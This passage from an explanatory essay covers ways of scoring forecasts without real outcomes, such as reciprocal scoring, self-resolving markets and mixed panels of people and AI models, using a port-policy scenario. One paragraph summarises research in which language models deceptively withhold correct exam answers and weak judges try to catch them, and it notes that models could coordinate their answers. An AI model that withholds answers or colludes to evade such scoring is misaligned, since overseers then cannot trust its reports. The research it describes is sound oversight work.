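Scoring forecasts against another panel's forecasts can also help compare policies. If the ministry asks how likely step (d) is if it cuts port fees, a forecaster may reason that the ministry would cut them only if shipping lines were already leaving, and so give a high probability even while believing that lower fees make the step less likely. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking about a policy that takes effect at once, with everything else unchanged. The ministry can't both cut the fees and leave them alone, so outcomes can't settle both versions of the question, but another panel's forecasts can be used to score both.

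Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue for using reciprocal scoring on far-off dangers, where feedback is slow. They want forecasters to predict probabilities and also each other's judgments of long-range scenarios, of how informative a question is and of how much an explanation adds. They accept that the gains may be modest and reach only one to five years ahead, but argue that they would still be worthwhile with so many lives at stake. The stakes are lower for a port, and the ministry would have to weigh the cost of two expert panels against a slightly better estimate.

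### When honesty pays

Paying forecasters to agree with another team can tempt them to hide what they know. A marine insurer who has seen a confidential contract may leave it out of the forecast, expecting the other team not to know about it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the same information, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. With three officials on the other team, that chance is 73%, so a small ministry panel could lose the knowledge it most needs.

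In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a way around this. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the estimate towards it. If the previous forecast was p, a forecaster's own was q and the last one was r, the payoff is

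r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

Suppose the market's estimate for step (d) is 0.30 and a shipping economist lowers it to 0.20. If the last forecast is 0.18, the economist earns 0.18 × ln(0.20 / 0.30) + 0.82 × ln(0.80 / 0.70), or about 0.037. At 1,000 euros per unit, that is 37 euros. If the last forecast is 0.35, the economist loses 55 euros. The calculation doesn't use the port's actual traffic. Forecasters who just repeat the market's 0.30 earn nothing.

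Honesty is the best strategy in this market if the other forecasters are honest too, all of them start from the same background beliefs, and each has some information of their own. Once the true outcome is known, one forecaster's information must not help predict another's. For each forecast being scored, the last forecaster must also see enough later forecasts to outweigh it. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too few people come after them.

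Ten copies of one AI model would break these conditions, since they all learned from the same text and have no information of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues call for tests of the design with real forecasters. A simpler idea, settling an ordinary betting market at its own closing price, has even less support. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble. In the one example it describes, the traders had believed real results would settle their bets.

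*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a related method, peer prediction, to language models. It scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model, the "expert", predict a third model's answer. Honesty is a stable strategy if all the models share background beliefs, and approximately so if there are many models with varied beliefs. The expert can be very weak. In the paper's tests, ordinary LLM judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times.

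Their questions came from exams in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine, where a model can withhold a correct answer it is able to give. The AI that wrote the port draft probably isn't withholding correct traffic figures for year ten. Peer prediction might still expose a model that overstates its confidence, but Qiu and colleagues' guarantees don't cover models that coordinate their answers.

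### Consistent, agreed and wrong

The official who rated each step 0.1 too high gave the whole port story a probability of 0.27, and the economist gave it 0.15. Both sets of numbers are consistent with the rules of probability, so we can't use a consistency check to choose between them. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150%.

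Agreement can fail in the same way, as Karger and colleagues' second study shows. In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Yet the median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 the forecast was about 110,000, and the toll had reached almost 317,000 by late September. The teams may still have ranked the policies well, and later research supports parts of their ranking. But forecasters who work separately can share a mistaken assumption, for instance about how long a pandemic will last.

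AI models seem to share more of their errors than people do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are off by 0.9 even though neither made a mistake. Shared errors like this raise the correlation between any good forecasters on such questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using estimation questions with fixed numerical answers. Across 15 small models, errors on the same question still had a correlation of 0.64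 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of outliers. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so using models from several companies would have helped little.

A reciprocal score between two AI panels could reward a mistake they share. Suppose both panels' forecasts wrongly assume that shipping lines always return once premiums fall. A model that forecast otherwise would lose points for differing from the other panel.

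### Mixing people and models

Adding people to the panel would reduce this risk more than adding models. Suppose all panel members are equally accurate, and their errors correlate at 0.77 between any two models and at 0.2 between any other pair, whether two people or a person and a model. Averaging three models is then equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters, and ten models to about 1.3. Three people are equivalent to about 2.1, and three people with three models to about 2.3. These correlations are only illustrative, but the results suggest that the ministry should spend its money on a few well-chosen people and add models as a cheap supplement.

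Panel members should also differ in what they know. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the combined COVID-19 forecast that American health authorities built from many research groups' models. The forecast beat a simple baseline by 34%, but would have beaten it by 97% if the models' errors had been unbiased and independent. A ministry panel might include the marine insurer, the shipping economist and someone who runs a rival port, rather than three people from the same consultancy.

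Several precautions follow from the evidence:

- The panel members write down their probabilities before they see the AI's answers or each other's.
- The models answer short questions about each step, without the narrative, and the ministry averages several runs of each.
- The ministry scores the models against the people's median, and the people against a second panel of people. Scoring models against models would reward their shared errors.
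- Some of the questions come due within two years, so that real outcomes affect part of everyone's score.

The first precaution matters because people who consult the same chatbot may adopt its errors. Spiro looked for this in Metaculus forecasts made before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear effect, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and an official who has just read an AI draft is probably easier to influence than they are.

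Even a panel of people and AI models isn't fully independent, because the models learned from what people wrote. Spiro found that before ChatGPT existed, people already tended to make mistakes on the same subjects as the models. That comparison covers only five subject areas, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between people and AI as proof.

### Scoring a complete scenario

None of these groups has applied its score to a complete scenario. Paleka and colleagues came closest by checking three linked steps. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock only propose to score judgments of scenarios.

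The ministry could run a full consistency check in an afternoon. The four steps of the port story form 15 combinations: each single step, each pair, each group of three, and all four. The official asks the AI for the probability of each combination in a separate, fresh conversation. Those 15 answers determine the chance of each of the 16 possible futures in which some steps happen and others don't. If any of these chances is negative, the AI's answers contradict each other. In the earlier example, the chance that the lines leave without a doubling of premiums would be 0.35 − 0.42, or −0.07.

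Passing the consistency checks would be weak evidence in the draft's favour, because the known link between consistency and accuracy comes from questions that were settled within days or months. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by the end of 2028. Researchers can then test whether more consistent forecasters are still more accurate over a few years.
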